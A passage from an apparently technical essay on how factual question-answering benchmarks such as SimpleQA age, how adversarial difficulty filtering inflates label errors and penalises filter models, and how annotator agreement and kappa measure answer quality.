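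The dataset covers seven languages, but the questions are the same in each. GPT-4.1 translated the Russian originals into English, and the English into French, German, Hebrew, Arabic and Chinese. The dataset therefore tests whether a classifier works in several languages, but its topics reflect what users of one assistant asked, such as how to contact the Russian bank Sberbank from abroad.

Pletenev and colleagues used 3,487 of the questions to train EG-E5, a classifier based on a multilingual model that represents text as numbers. On the other 1,270 questions, it scored a weighted F1 of 0.906, compared with 0.807 for GPT-4.1 given ten worked examples and 0.637 expected from random guessing. Weighted F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed separately for timeless and mutable questions and then averaged in proportion to class size.

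Two other general-purpose models, Llama 3.1 70B (0.875) and Qwen 2.5 32B (0.874), scored higher than GPT-4.1. EG-E5 also had an advantage because it was trained on thousands of questions labelled under the same guidelines as the test set. On FreshQA, which other people wrote and labelled, it scored lower, at 0.848, even though Pletenev and colleagues had used FreshQA to validate their models during development. A designer with a different kind of question should probably expect a score closer to 0.848.

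A model's uncertainty is a poor substitute for such a classifier. Across 11 models, two standard uncertainty measures had correlations of 0.17 to 0.35 with whether a question was mutable. Models often give outdated facts with high confidence and are often unsure of obscure facts that will never change.

EG-E5's typical mistakes show why the task is difficult:

| Type of question | Wrongly labelled timeless | Wrongly labelled mutable |
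|---|---|---|
| Superlatives | What is the most popular social network in the world? | How long did the shortest war in history last? |
| People | How many works has Stephen King written? | How old is Ded Moroz (a figure from Russian folklore)? |
| Geography | What is the length of the Amazon River? | What is the area of Liechtenstein? |
| Dates | When will the full moon be in April? | Who was recognized as the best actor in 2024? |

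Many of these cases cannot be classified from their wording alone. Superlatives are worded the same way whether they describe a passing fashion or a finished war. The number of books an author has written is fixed only once the author has died, so the classifier needs information about whether Stephen King is alive. It also needs today's date to determine that the awards for 2024 are over.

EG-E5 labelled timeless questions as mutable twice as often as it made the opposite mistake. This bias is fairly safe when filtering a large pool of candidates, because losing a good question usually does less harm than keeping one whose answer will change. It matters more when measuring how many questions in a dataset are mutable, because the estimate may be too high.

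Pletenev and colleagues used EG-E5 for both purposes. It labelled 18% of the questions in Natural Questions as mutable, compared with 6% in TriviaQA and an average of about 10% across six older datasets. Some changes were predictable, such as the host of the next Winter Olympics. Natural Questions gives Beijing, but the answer in 2025 was Milan, and that también expired after the Milan games took place in February 2026. Others were harder to foresee, such as South Africa replacing Nigeria as the largest economy in Africa.

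Llama 3.1 8B, working without documents, matched the reference answer on 39.9% of the timeless questions in Natural Questions and 34.4% of the mutable ones. On TriviaQA, it matched 66.1% and 58.1%. Outdated reference answers may explain part of the gap, and mutable questions may also be harder to answer from memory.

### Measuring how far a dataset has drifted

A question whose answer can change distorts a score only after the answer changes. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this had happened in five datasets. They first used a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, to pick out the time-sensitive questions by majority vote over three attempts. In a check of 150 questions, this method found every question that human annotators considered time-sensitive, and 90% of its decisions agreed with theirs. On 18 and 19 July 2025, a second program searched the web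 for the current answer to each selected question.

For each question, let *r* be the reference answer, *w* the current answer from the web and *m* the model's response. *N* is the number of time-sensitive questions in the dataset. Jiang and colleagues define two main measures:

- Dataset Drift Score = (number of questions where *r* ≠ *w*) / *N*
- Evaluation Misleading Rate = (number of questions where *m* = *w* and *m* ≠ *r*) / *N*

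The drift score depends only on the dataset, while the misleading rate also depends on the model. The misleading rate counts only responses that are right today but lose credit because the reference answer is outdated. For example, the dataset SelfAware gives China as the world's most populous country. The current answer is India, so this question adds to SelfAware's drift score, but it adds to a model's misleading rate only if the model answers India.

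The reported drift scores range from 24% to 64%, but these are percentages of only the time-sensitive questions, which are a minority in every dataset. Multiplying a dataset's drift score by its share of time-sensitive questions gives a rough figure for the whole dataset.

| Dataset | Time-sensitive questions | Reported drift among them | Implied drift in the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2.2% | 37.1% | 0.8% |
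| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 13.8% | 63.8% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 10.2% | 24.2% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 19.6% | 36.9% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware (answerable questions from older sets) | 11.2% | 28.3% | 3.2% |

The highest and lowest drift scores are doubtful because they conflict with other results in the same paper. On BoolQ, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of the time-sensitive questions. Its misleading rate, the share of questions where its response matched the current answer but not the reference answer, was 17.1%. Its response therefore matched both answers on 60.7% of the questions, so at most about 39% of the reference answers can have drifted, compared with the reported 64%.

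The figure for Natural Questions, by contrast, seems too low. GPT-4o-mini gave a current answer that the reference contradicted on 24.1% of the questions, and the paper's accuracy figures imply that it gave an outdated answer that the reference supported on another 11.0%. The reference and current answers differ in both cases, so drift should be at least 35%. The two doubtful scores also match, to two decimal places, the accuracy that the paper reports for Qwen2.5-14B on the same datasets, which suggests a copying error. With the corrected limits, drift in the whole dataset would be at most 5.4% for BoolQ and at least 3.6% for Natural Questions. The other three scores fit the rest of the results to within about a point.

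Combining the two papers gives another estimate for Natural Questions. If 18% of the questions are mutable, as EG-E5's labels indicate, and the answers to 24% of those have changed, then about 4% of the whole dataset has changed (0.18 × 0.24). This estimate is only illustrative, even apart from the doubt about the 24%, because Jiang and colleagues measured drift among the 10% of questions that their own method selected. Given EG-E5's bias, some of the additional questions it labels as mutable are probably stable, so the drift rate among its 18% is likely to be lower.

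Drift scores can also include errors unrelated to time. Human reviewers accepted 89.5% of 105 sampled web search answers. The formula counts a difference as drift even when the search answer is wrong and the reference is still right, or when the reference was wrong from the start, which is a real possibility for Natural Questions.

The misleading rates ranged from 7.6% to 24.1% across eight models and five datasets. GPT-4o-mini, which gave the most current answers, had the highest rate on most of the datasets. To adjust a model's overall accuracy, Jiang and colleagues multiply its misleading rate by the share of time-sensitive questions and add the result. On Natural Questions, this adds about 2.5 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and about 1 point for Llama-3.2-3B. Outdated references therefore lower most scores only modestly, but they affect up-to-date models more, and a difference of 1.5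 points could change the order of two similar models.

### Has SimpleQA drifted?

Wei and colleagues tried to keep questions whose answers could change out of SimpleQA from the start. They ran an automatic check for such questions, and they also asked the second trainer whether each answer would stay the same over time, removing the question if the trainer said no. A third trainer later answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and the most common faults this exposed were ambiguity, conflicting sources and multiple correct answers. Wei and colleagues don't mention changed answers among these faults, but little time had passed for any to change.

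No published audit appears to have counted how many of SimpleQA's reference answers have changed since its release. The closest work is a 2025 cleaning of the dataset by Haas and colleagues, who compared reference answers with their original sources and with the output of models that could search the web. Of the 1,218 questions that reached this stage, they removed 145, or about 12%, because the wording was ambiguous or the sources could not be reconciled, and they also corrected some answers. An answer that had changed since 2024 could have shown up as a conflict between sources, but Haas and colleagues don't say how many conflicts had that cause.

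Some questions in the cleaned version could still expire. One asks which district of Sikkim, in India, has the Regional Transport Office code SK-06. The answer, Soreng, became a district only in 2021, so the question would fail the rule that a fact should have lasted 20 to 30 years. The question is also in the present tense and names no date, so its answer could change if the state government redraws districts or reassigns codes. Another asks how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department, without naming a season. The series was still running when SimpleQA came out, so a later episode could add to or revise his history. Such questions may be rare, but counting them would require checking the current answers.

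### Updating answers and adding dated questions

Instead of choosing stable facts, dataset builders can update the reference answers as facts change. Vu and colleagues do this for FreshQA while keeping the questions the same. They gave each question an expected date for its next review and left out any whose answer was likely to change more than once a week. They ask researchers to use the latest version as soon as possible after its release.

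This keeps the questions natural, but the work never ends. The answer key also changes, so scores from different years are not directly comparable. For models that answer from memory, the results largely reflect when training ended. In April 2023, GPT-4 never scored above 15% on questions that required fast-changing or recent knowledge, and it refused to answer 60% of the fast-changing ones. A model can also give the right answer from outdated information. *Succession* was the latest winner of the Emmy for best drama series when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper, but it had also won in 2020, so a model trained in 2021 could answer correctly without knowing about the later win.

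*Rethinking All Evidence* (2025) describes an automatic version of this repair. For the question "Who scored the most points in their NBA career?", its program replaced the stored answer, Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, with LeBron James and added the date of the repair to the answer. The question stayed the same, so the answer will need replacing again if another player passes James. Limiting the question to a date before James took the record would have kept Abdul-Jabbar correct permanently.

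Li and colleagues add 200 questions to FinCutBench each month and keep the old ones. Each new question is about a financial fact that became public that month. By September 2026 the dataset covered 45 months and had 9,000 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. Because each question is about a fact tied to a specific date, its answer should not change. The new questions let the dataset test recent knowledge, which a fixed set of questions from 2023 cannot do.

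Producing each monthly batch of questions takes considerable work. The team buys research reports, and a language model reads them and writes questions. A second model, which does not see the first one's conversation, rereads the evidence and checks that each question has only one answer. Separate calculations confirm the numbers in questions based on market data. Each batch appears in the middle or later part of the following month. Three experts reviewed a sample of 126 report-based questions, and each question had approval from at least two, but the sample came from only three of the 45 months.

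New questions also make results from different months hard to compare. If accuracy falls in a later month, the model may lack the knowledge, or that month's questions may be harder. Li and colleagues therefore gave the same questions to older models from the Qwen2.5 family, whose accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing. The accuracy of the five newer models in this comparison fell by more than that of the older ones, so harder questions alone probably don't explain the decline.

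*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) avoids regular updates by writing time limits into its questions. The dataset has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of 3 to 10 items, validated as of 31 December 2024. Lists are especially vulnerable to change because one new or outdated item makes the whole reference answer wrong. If each item independently had a 99% chance of remaining valid for a year, all the items in a ten-item list would have about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of remaining valid.

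The time limits can change a question's meaning. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran replace "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" with "Which Flying Star Cafe locations opened from 2000 to 2024?" The new question has a fixed answer, but it leaves out branches that opened before 2000 and includes later ones that have since closed. Someone looking for a place to eat would need the answer to the original question.

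## Keeping only the questions that models get wrong

"What is the capital of France?" has one answer that is unlikely to change, but two strong models will both answer it correctly, so it can't be used to tell which one knows more. Designers therefore use adversarial filtering. They test each candidate question on one or more models, called filter models, and keep it only if some or all of them answer it wrongly. This makes the dataset harder, but it also raises the share of questions with faulty reference answers and can lower the filter models' scores more than other models' scores.

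### SimpleQA's rule

SimpleQA's difficulty rule required at least one of four responses from OpenAI models to be incorrect. Writers applied the rule as they drafted each question, and if none of the responses was incorrect, they had to start a new question. For most of the project, all four responses came from GPT-4 models with different release dates. Towards the end, Wei and colleagues replaced one of these models with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and the dataset somewhat informative about smaller models.

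Suppose each response to a question is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and is otherwise incorrect. All four responses are correct with probability *p*⁴, so the question is kept with probability 1 − *p*⁴.

| Chance that each response is correct | Chance that the question survives |
|---|---|
| 99% | 4% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 99% |

The rule mainly removes very easy questions. It keeps nearly every question that the models answer correctly half the time. In practice the four models were closely related and probably made many of the same errors, so fewer questions survive. If the models always succeeded or failed together, a question they answer correctly 90% of the time would survive only 10% of the time.

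Replacing one GPT-4 model with GPT-3.5 can make easy questions much more likely to be kept. If each GPT-4 model answers a question correctly 98% of the time and GPT-3.5 does so 50% of the time, the question has an 8% chance of being kept with four GPT-4 models, but a 53% chance with three GPT-4 models and GPT-3.5.

An abstention does not count as an incorrect response under this rule, so if all four models said they didn't know the answer, the writer had to drop the question, however obscure it was. SimpleQA therefore favours questions that at least one of OpenAI's models answered incorrectly.

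The rule may also have made the questions more repetitive. Writers lost time on each rejected question, so a writer who found a type of question that models regularly got wrong had a reason to write more of that type. SimpleQA contains 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues suggest that poorly aligned incentives for the writers caused this kind of repetition, although they don't attribute it specifically to the difficulty rule.

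### Faulty answers look like difficult questions

Keeping only the questions that a model gets wrong raises the share of label errors, meaning questions whose reference answer is wrong or is only one of several right answers. A model can answer such a question correctly and still be marked wrong, so the question is kept. Questions without label errors are kept only when the model answers incorrectly.

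Suppose a designer has 1,000 candidate questions, 20 of them with wrong reference answers. A single filter model answers 60% of the other 980 correctly, so the filter removes 588 and keeps 392. It also keeps all 20 faulty questions, provided the model never gives the wrong reference answer. The share of faulty questions rises from 2% to 4.9% (20 out of 412).

More generally, if a share *e* of the candidates is faulty and the filter model correctly answers a share *a* of the sound ones, the faulty share after filtering is *e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)). The table compares three rules, starting from 2% faulty candidates and assuming that the models make errors independently.

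| Accuracy on sound questions | Keep if one model is wrong | Keep if at least one of four is wrong | Keep if all of three are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| 60% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 24.2% |
| 90% | 16.9% | 5.6% | 95.3% |

SimpleQA's rule, in the third column, does the least damage because it also keeps most of the sound questions. Requiring all the filter models to fail does the most damage. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which brings the figures for rules with several models closer to those for a single model. The 95.3% is therefore an extreme case, but every rule adds more label errors as the filter models improve.

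A designer can limit the problem by checking answers after filtering. SimpleQA's second annotators worked at that stage, so they could remove questions that had passed the filter because they were faulty. If the designer checks answers first, any errors the check misses make up a larger share of the dataset after filtering.

Haas and colleagues' scores suggest that faulty questions do look difficult. When they removed the 145 ambiguous or disputed questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score rose from 54.0% to 56.5%. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so its F-score is close to its accuracy. The change implies that Gemini had scored only about 36% on the removed questions, ignoring the effect of answers they corrected at the same stage.

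### Effects on measured calibration

A filter can also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on each of 100 questions and answers 70 of them correctly. A designer keeps the 30 that it gets wrong and then tests the same model on those 30. The result depends on whether its errors are random or repeat:

- *Random errors*: the model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly on every try. It answers about 21 of the 30 correctly, so its accuracy still matches its stated confidence.
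- *Repeated errors*: the model always fails on the same 30 questions. It answers none of them correctly and looks badly overconfident, although its stated confidence was accurate for the original 100.

Real models are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a model states 80% confidence on 100 questions, always answers 60 of them correctly, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 40. It averages 80 correct answers, which matches its confidence. The filter keeps about 20 questions, all from the uncertain 40, and the model answers about half of those correctly when tested again. The filter alone creates a 30-percentage-point gap between confidence and accuracy.

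This matters for SimpleQA because Wei and colleagues found that models overstated their confidence on it. The filter models and the models in the calibration test were all from OpenAI, so the filter may have caused some of the measured overconfidence. The effect should be smaller than in these examples, since SimpleQA's rule kept most questions that its filter models found at all difficult. Repeating the calibration test on the rejected questions would show how large the effect was.

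For o1-preview, answer frequency matched accuracy, which is some evidence that the filter did not mainly select questions on which that model repeats the same wrong answer. If it had, the model's most frequent answers would have been wrong much more often than their frequency suggested. Filtering can also distort labels of what a filter model knows, because it removes many of the questions that the model can answer.

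### Whether filter models lose more than others

A dataset that is harder for every model can still be unfair if it is hardest for the models that helped select the questions. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 models that were small by later standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters. They adapted an existing algorithm called AFLite, which filters a dataset in rounds:

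1. The designer trains the filter model on a sample of the task and uses it to convert every item into a list of numbers.
2. Many simple classifiers each learn from a random part of the training data and predict the answers to the remaining items.
3. The algorithm removes the items that a large enough share of the classifiers predict correctly, and starts another round until few items are left to remove.

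Phang and colleagues ran the algorithm on four datasets, using each of the 18 models as the filter. Two of the datasets test how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first, and two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. Stronger filter models generally produced datasets that were harder for all the models. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

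Filtering hurt the filter model more than the others. When Phang and colleagues tested each model on data it had filtered itself, all but the weakest dropped several places in the ranking. The weakest had little or no room to fall, and no model rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter model. Some of this instability is expected, because strong filters squeezed all the MNLI scores into a range of about ten points, where a few answers can change a model's rank.

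The filtered datasets also contained more items on which human annotators had disagreed. This fits the calculation about label errors, although Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the items were mislabeled, ambiguous or just hard.

SimpleQA's writers saw how models responded as they composed questions, so two other datasets in Phang and colleagues' paper are a closer comparison. For ANLI, people wrote sentence pairs that a chosen model would misjudge, using BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the second and third. In the later rounds, most models scored near chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. AdversarialQA, a reading test written against three models, was also harder for every model, and somewhat more so for the ones used to build it. Only two of the models used to build these datasets were among the 18 tested, so Phang and colleagues draw no firm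 conclusion from these results. They suggest filtering with a varied group of models, which might spread the penalty but would still favour items on which annotators disagree.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions from exams for Ukrainian judges. Some can be answered from the options alone because only one of the four reads like real law. To remove these, Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options, eight times per item with the order reshuffled, and dropped items that it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% with the question hidden, below the 25% expected from guessing.

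GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items with the question still hidden. A preference for certain option positions cannot explain this score, because GPT-5.6 chose the four positions about equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Ovcharov tested later, scored 49.3%. The items removed by the filter did have a real weakness, though, since eleven of the twelve other models in the main test scored between 52% and 79% on a sample of them.

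Models that picked the same option as Haiku more often tended to have a larger drop in score from the removed items to the kept ones. The correlation was 0.58 across eleven models, excluding a twelfth that answered "A" 92% of the time. A filter keeps items that its model answers incorrectly, so models that make similar choices tend to get those items wrong too.

SimpleQA has no answer options, so the weakness that Ovcharov studied cannot occur there. However, his results show that removing the questions one model can answer does not remove those that a stronger or different model can answer. They also suggest that filtering may lower the scores of models related to the filter model more than those of unrelated models.

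Designers can look for this kind of bias by comparing the models used for filtering with outside models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused. Bias from this filter would therefore raise those families' safety scores. The paper compares them with three models from outside the filter and attributes the differences to the models' abilities. With only three outside models, such a comparison can miss a small bias.

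### SimpleQA Verified's difficulty filter

Haas and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as filter models for SimpleQA Verified. They applied the filter whenever they had to choose among questions. When several questions shared a source page, for example, they kept one at random from those that all three models had answered incorrectly, or from the whole group if there were none. They also favoured difficult questions when removing near-duplicates and balancing topics and answer types.

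Cleaning the dataset made it easier, so SimpleQA Verified filtered it once more at the end, removing 73 of the remaining 1,073 questions that every filter model answered correctly. The score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not a filter model, dropped from 58.4% to 55.6%, about the drop expected if it had known nearly all of the 73 answers.

This last step can lower a filter model's score more than that of an equally good model. GPT-4o answered 344 of the final 1,000 questions correctly. Assuming it would repeat its correct answers to the 73 removed questions, it would get 417 of the 1,073 right, or 38.9%, so removing them lowered its score by about 4.5 points. Another model might also get 417 right, but only 50 of the 73. It would then have 367 correct answers on the final set, putting it 2.3 points ahead of GPT-4o.

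The table shows how some F-scores changed between the two datasets. The SimpleQA scores are calculated from the changes Haas and colleagues report, and an asterisk marks the changes they found statistically significant.

| Model | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.9% | 39.9% | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 34.9% | −3.5* |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.3% | 28.3% | −4.0* |
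| DeepSeek R1 | 31.9% | 33.3% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.6% | 28.2% | −1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1% | 18.7% | −4.4* |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 23.4% | +2.9* |

GPT-4o is the only filter model among the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested, and its score fell more from SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified than any other OpenAI model's. The scores of the two Claude models, both successors of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fell even more. These changes affected the ranking. Claude Opus 4 was slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 on SimpleQA but five points behind it on SimpleQA Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell behind o4-mini.

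A penalty on filter models and their relatives would produce these changes, but the changes don't prove that one exists. The final dataset also has fewer questions about dates, accepts a range of answers for many numbers, and leaves out questions whose sources were on websites that restrict AI developers' use of their content. Any of these differences could favour some models over others. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer about two-thirds of the questions, while most of the larger models answered nearly all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the successor of the third filter model, lost only 1.4 points, which could be due to chance.

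Separating these causes would require a second version of the dataset, built with the same cleaning steps but with questions chosen at random instead of by difficulty. If the scores of GPT-4o and the Claude models fell just as much on that version, the difficulty filter would not be the cause. Haas and colleagues report scores for each stage only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their results are not enough to tell the causes apart. A designer can avoid this problem by not ranking the models used as filters, although related models may still be at a disadvantage.

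### Why designers filter anyway

Wei and colleagues tested four Anthropic models to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. They concluded that the dataset is probably challenging for leading models in general.

Claude scored lower partly because it declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude was correct 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. Claude may have declined the questions it was more likely to get wrong, or the filter may have lowered GPT-4o's score by a few points. Claude still got more than half of its attempted questions wrong, so the questions were not difficult only for OpenAI's models.

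The other argument for filtering is that easy questions waste effort. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions, and both answer the same 500 easy ones correctly. Of the other 500, one model answers 250 correctly and the other 200. They score 75% and 70%, but would score 50% and 40% without the easy questions. The better model leads by 50 answers either way, but the shorter test costs half as much to run, and its designers have half as many answers to verify.

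How easy a question is depends on the model. SimpleQA is so hard for small models that it barely separates them: GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6%, o1-mini 8.1% and Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%. Measuring how often a model makes mistakes in general also requires easy questions. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly, but its error rate on unfiltered questions would be lower, because the filter removed questions that models like it answered correctly.

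### How long the difficulty lasted

When SimpleQA came out in October 2024, the best model that Wei and colleagues tested, o1-preview, answered 42.7% of it correctly. By December 2025, the best score had risen to 72.1%, which Google DeepMind (2025) reported for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two datasets differ, but Haas and colleagues found that, on average, models scored about the same on both.

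Published scores for the strongest models of late 2026 are hard to find, and scores from different periods may not be comparable. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that runs SimpleQA Verified on new models, changed its prompt on 27 August 2026 and retired its earlier scores. Epoch now tells models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for their best guess. With the old prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the questions, so it could not have scored above 18%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had declined only 2%. Across the models Epoch retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%. A higher score with the new prompt may therefore reflect more guessing rather than more knowledge.

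A public dataset can also become easier if its questions and answers end up in training data. Epoch suspects this happened with SimpleQA Verified and Alibaba's model Qwen3-Max-Instruct.

Once models answer most of a dataset correctly, its designers can filter it again. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs AA-Omniscience, did this in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower on the new version, although the models had not changed.

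Filtering again with stronger models also brings back the problem of wrong reference answers and makes it worse, because they make up a larger share of the questions kept. Suppose 3% of a dataset's reference answers are wrong and every model loses credit on those questions. Those questions account for 5% of the apparent errors of a model with 40% accuracy, about 11% at 72% accuracy, and 30% at 90%. A designer who keeps only the questions that the strongest current models get wrong therefore needs to check the answers again.

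## Checking answers with second annotators, sources and later audits

Wei and colleagues verified SimpleQA's answers after applying the difficulty rule. Each writer had submitted an answer and a link to a supporting web page. A second AI trainer then searched for the answer without seeing the writer's, and listed one to three sources.

To stay in the dataset, a question had to pass three tests:

- *Matching answers*: a ChatGPT classifier judged that the two trainers had given the same answer.
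- *Yes/no judgments*: the second trainer said that the question had a single, indisputable answer and that this answer would stay the same over time.
- *Two domains*: the sources came from at least two different website domains.

Comparing answers exposes individual mistakes. If a writer types 1986 where the page has 1968, a second trainer who hasn't seen the mistake will probably find 1968. The yes/no judgments are for questions whose answer is unsettled even though two people might give the same one. *Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li et al., 2025) excludes the question of who wrote the classic novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* because opinions differ, but two trainers in a hurry could easily both give the first name they find.

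The domain rule gives only weak protection against an error on a single website, because a site that copied its facts from Wikipedia counts as a second domain. A page can also count without containing the answer. Haas and colleagues later checked the links and found that some were invalid or irrelevant, including one to an NFT (a digital token that records ownership of an item).

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues gave three annotators each question, an answer that Gemini 2.5 Pro had found by searching the web, and a supporting link. The annotators had to look beyond the link and reject an answer if they found no support for it or if reliable sources disagreed. Checking a proposed answer is faster than answering from scratch, but an annotator who has just read "1986" may search for pages that confirm it and never see a page that gives 1968.

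### The third trainer's check

Once SimpleQA was complete, a third trainer answered 1,000 questions chosen at random. A ChatGPT grader marked 944 of the answers correct and 56 incorrect. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and sorted them by cause.

| Cause of the mismatch | Answers |
|---|---|
| The grader rejected a correct answer | 15 |
| The trainer gave an incomplete answer, such as a year instead of a month and year | 7 |
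| The trainer contradicted the source they cited | 6 |
| The question or reference answer had a real fault | 28 |

One of the real faults arose because History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. Counting only the real faults, the estimated error rate is 2.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 3%. It would have been twice as high if the apparent faults had also been counted.

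With 28 faults in 1,000 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the fault rate is about 1.9% to 4.0%. For all 4,326 questions, the estimate is about 121 faulty ones, with an interval of about 84 to 174.

The interval accounts only for sampling error, not for faults that the third trainer had no chance of exposing. Suppose some questions have two right answers, and people who search find each one half the time. The first two trainers agree on half of these questions, which stay in the dataset. The third trainer then gives the other answer for half of those, and the check misses the rest.

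The check is less effective when one answer is much easier to find. If 90% of searchers find answer X and 10% find answer Y, the first two trainers agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Among the questions kept, the third trainer disagrees with the stored answer only 11% of the time. Models probably favour the better-known answer too, so such a question distorts scores less than an evenly divided one. Even so, the true share of label errors is probably higher than 2.8%, which is better read as the share of questions with a fault that one more person's search could reveal.

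### What agreement between annotators proves

When two people independently give the same answer, they are unlikely to have both slipped. Suppose each trainer makes an unrelated mistake on 4% of questions, close to the third trainer's total error rate of 4.1%. Both would then make a mistake on 0.16% of questions (0.04 × 0.04), or about 7 of 4,326. Most of those 7 would still fail the comparison, because the two wrong answers would usually differ. The third trainer's own slips came to only 1.3%, and at that rate the expected number of questions where both slip is below one.

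Coincidence therefore explains very few of the estimated 121 faulty questions. In most of them, both trainers must have reached the same answer because they relied on the same source or because the question had more than one right answer. Adding more annotators who work the same way would remove few of these faults.

Trainers often relied on the same source, Wikipedia, which is a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions (81%). The next most common source, the fan encyclopedia site Fandom, appears for 410. If a Wikipedia article has the wrong year, two trainers who read it will agree on that year, and a third may confirm it.

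In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) measured how often Wikipedia contradicts itself. They drew 700 facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a program called CLAIRE to search the rest of the encyclopedia for conflicting passages. CLAIRE flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed a contradiction for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700 (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The true rate may be higher, because CLAIRE can miss contradictions.

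One article says that François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. An annotator could find a supporting page for either date and stop looking.

The same team estimated that 4.0% of the questions in Min's dataset of clarified questions have an answer that Wikipedia contradicts somewhere. If the 3.3% rate held for SimpleQA's 3,500 Wikipedia-supported questions, about 115 would have a contradicted answer. Many of those answers would still be right, since the contradicting statement may be the wrong one.

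Semnani and colleagues collected contradictions in a larger dataset, and 54.7% of them were numerical. Of those numerical contradictions, 42% were off by one, often in a date or year. Nearly a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and an error of one year makes such an answer wrong.

### Measuring agreement on yes/no judgments

Raw agreement is a reasonable measure for answers to the questions, because two people who guess will almost never name the same obscure person or date. It is misleading for yes/no judgments that are nearly always yes. If two annotators checking whether questions are timeless each said yes at random 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of the questions (0.95² + 0.05²).

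Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The result is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The random annotators score 0 despite agreeing 90.5% of the time. Suppose instead that two annotators read 1,000 questions carefully, and each still says no to 50.

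| | B says yes | B says no |
|---|---|---|
| **A says yes** | 930 | 20 |
| **A says no** | 20 | 30 |

They agree on 96% of the questions, only 5.5 points more than the random pair, but their kappa is 0.58. The improvement over the random pair comes from the 30 questions that both reject, compared with 2 or 3 expected by chance.

Kappa also depends on how common each judgment is, so values from different tasks are hard to compare. If both annotators said yes half the time, 96% agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a model grader and a string-matching program sorted 1,770 responses into three classes and agreed on 96.6% of them. Kappa was 0.94 because the responses were spread over the classes, which made chance agreement much lower.

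The table also gives a rough estimate of how many faulty questions remain, if every "no" is justified and the annotators notice faults independently. A noticed 30 of the 50 faults that B noticed, so A notices about 60% of all faults. Since A noticed 50 faults in total, there are about 83 faulty questions. Dropping every question that either annotator rejects removes 70 of them and leaves about 13, while relying on one annotator leaves about 33. If both annotators tend to miss the same faults, more remain in either case.

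For SimpleQA, only the second trainer gave these judgments, so agreement can't be measured. For Chinese SimpleQA, He and colleagues had two annotators judge each question and discarded it if either objected. For FACTS Search, a Google dataset, Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that three raters all marked correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Requiring unanimity also removes good questions. If each rater wrongly rejects 5% of the good questions at random, only 86% of them pass all three raters.

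A low kappa doesn't show which annotator is wrong. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a study of questions that a supplied text only partly answers, the author and a model grader agreed on 18 of 30 items in one round, with a kappa of 0.45. An earlier round with simpler categories had reached 0.89. Of the 12 disagreements in the later round, five were the author's errors, three were the grader's, and four were borderline. With samples this small, reading the disagreements is more informative than the kappa.

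### Reducing SimpleQA to 1,000 questions

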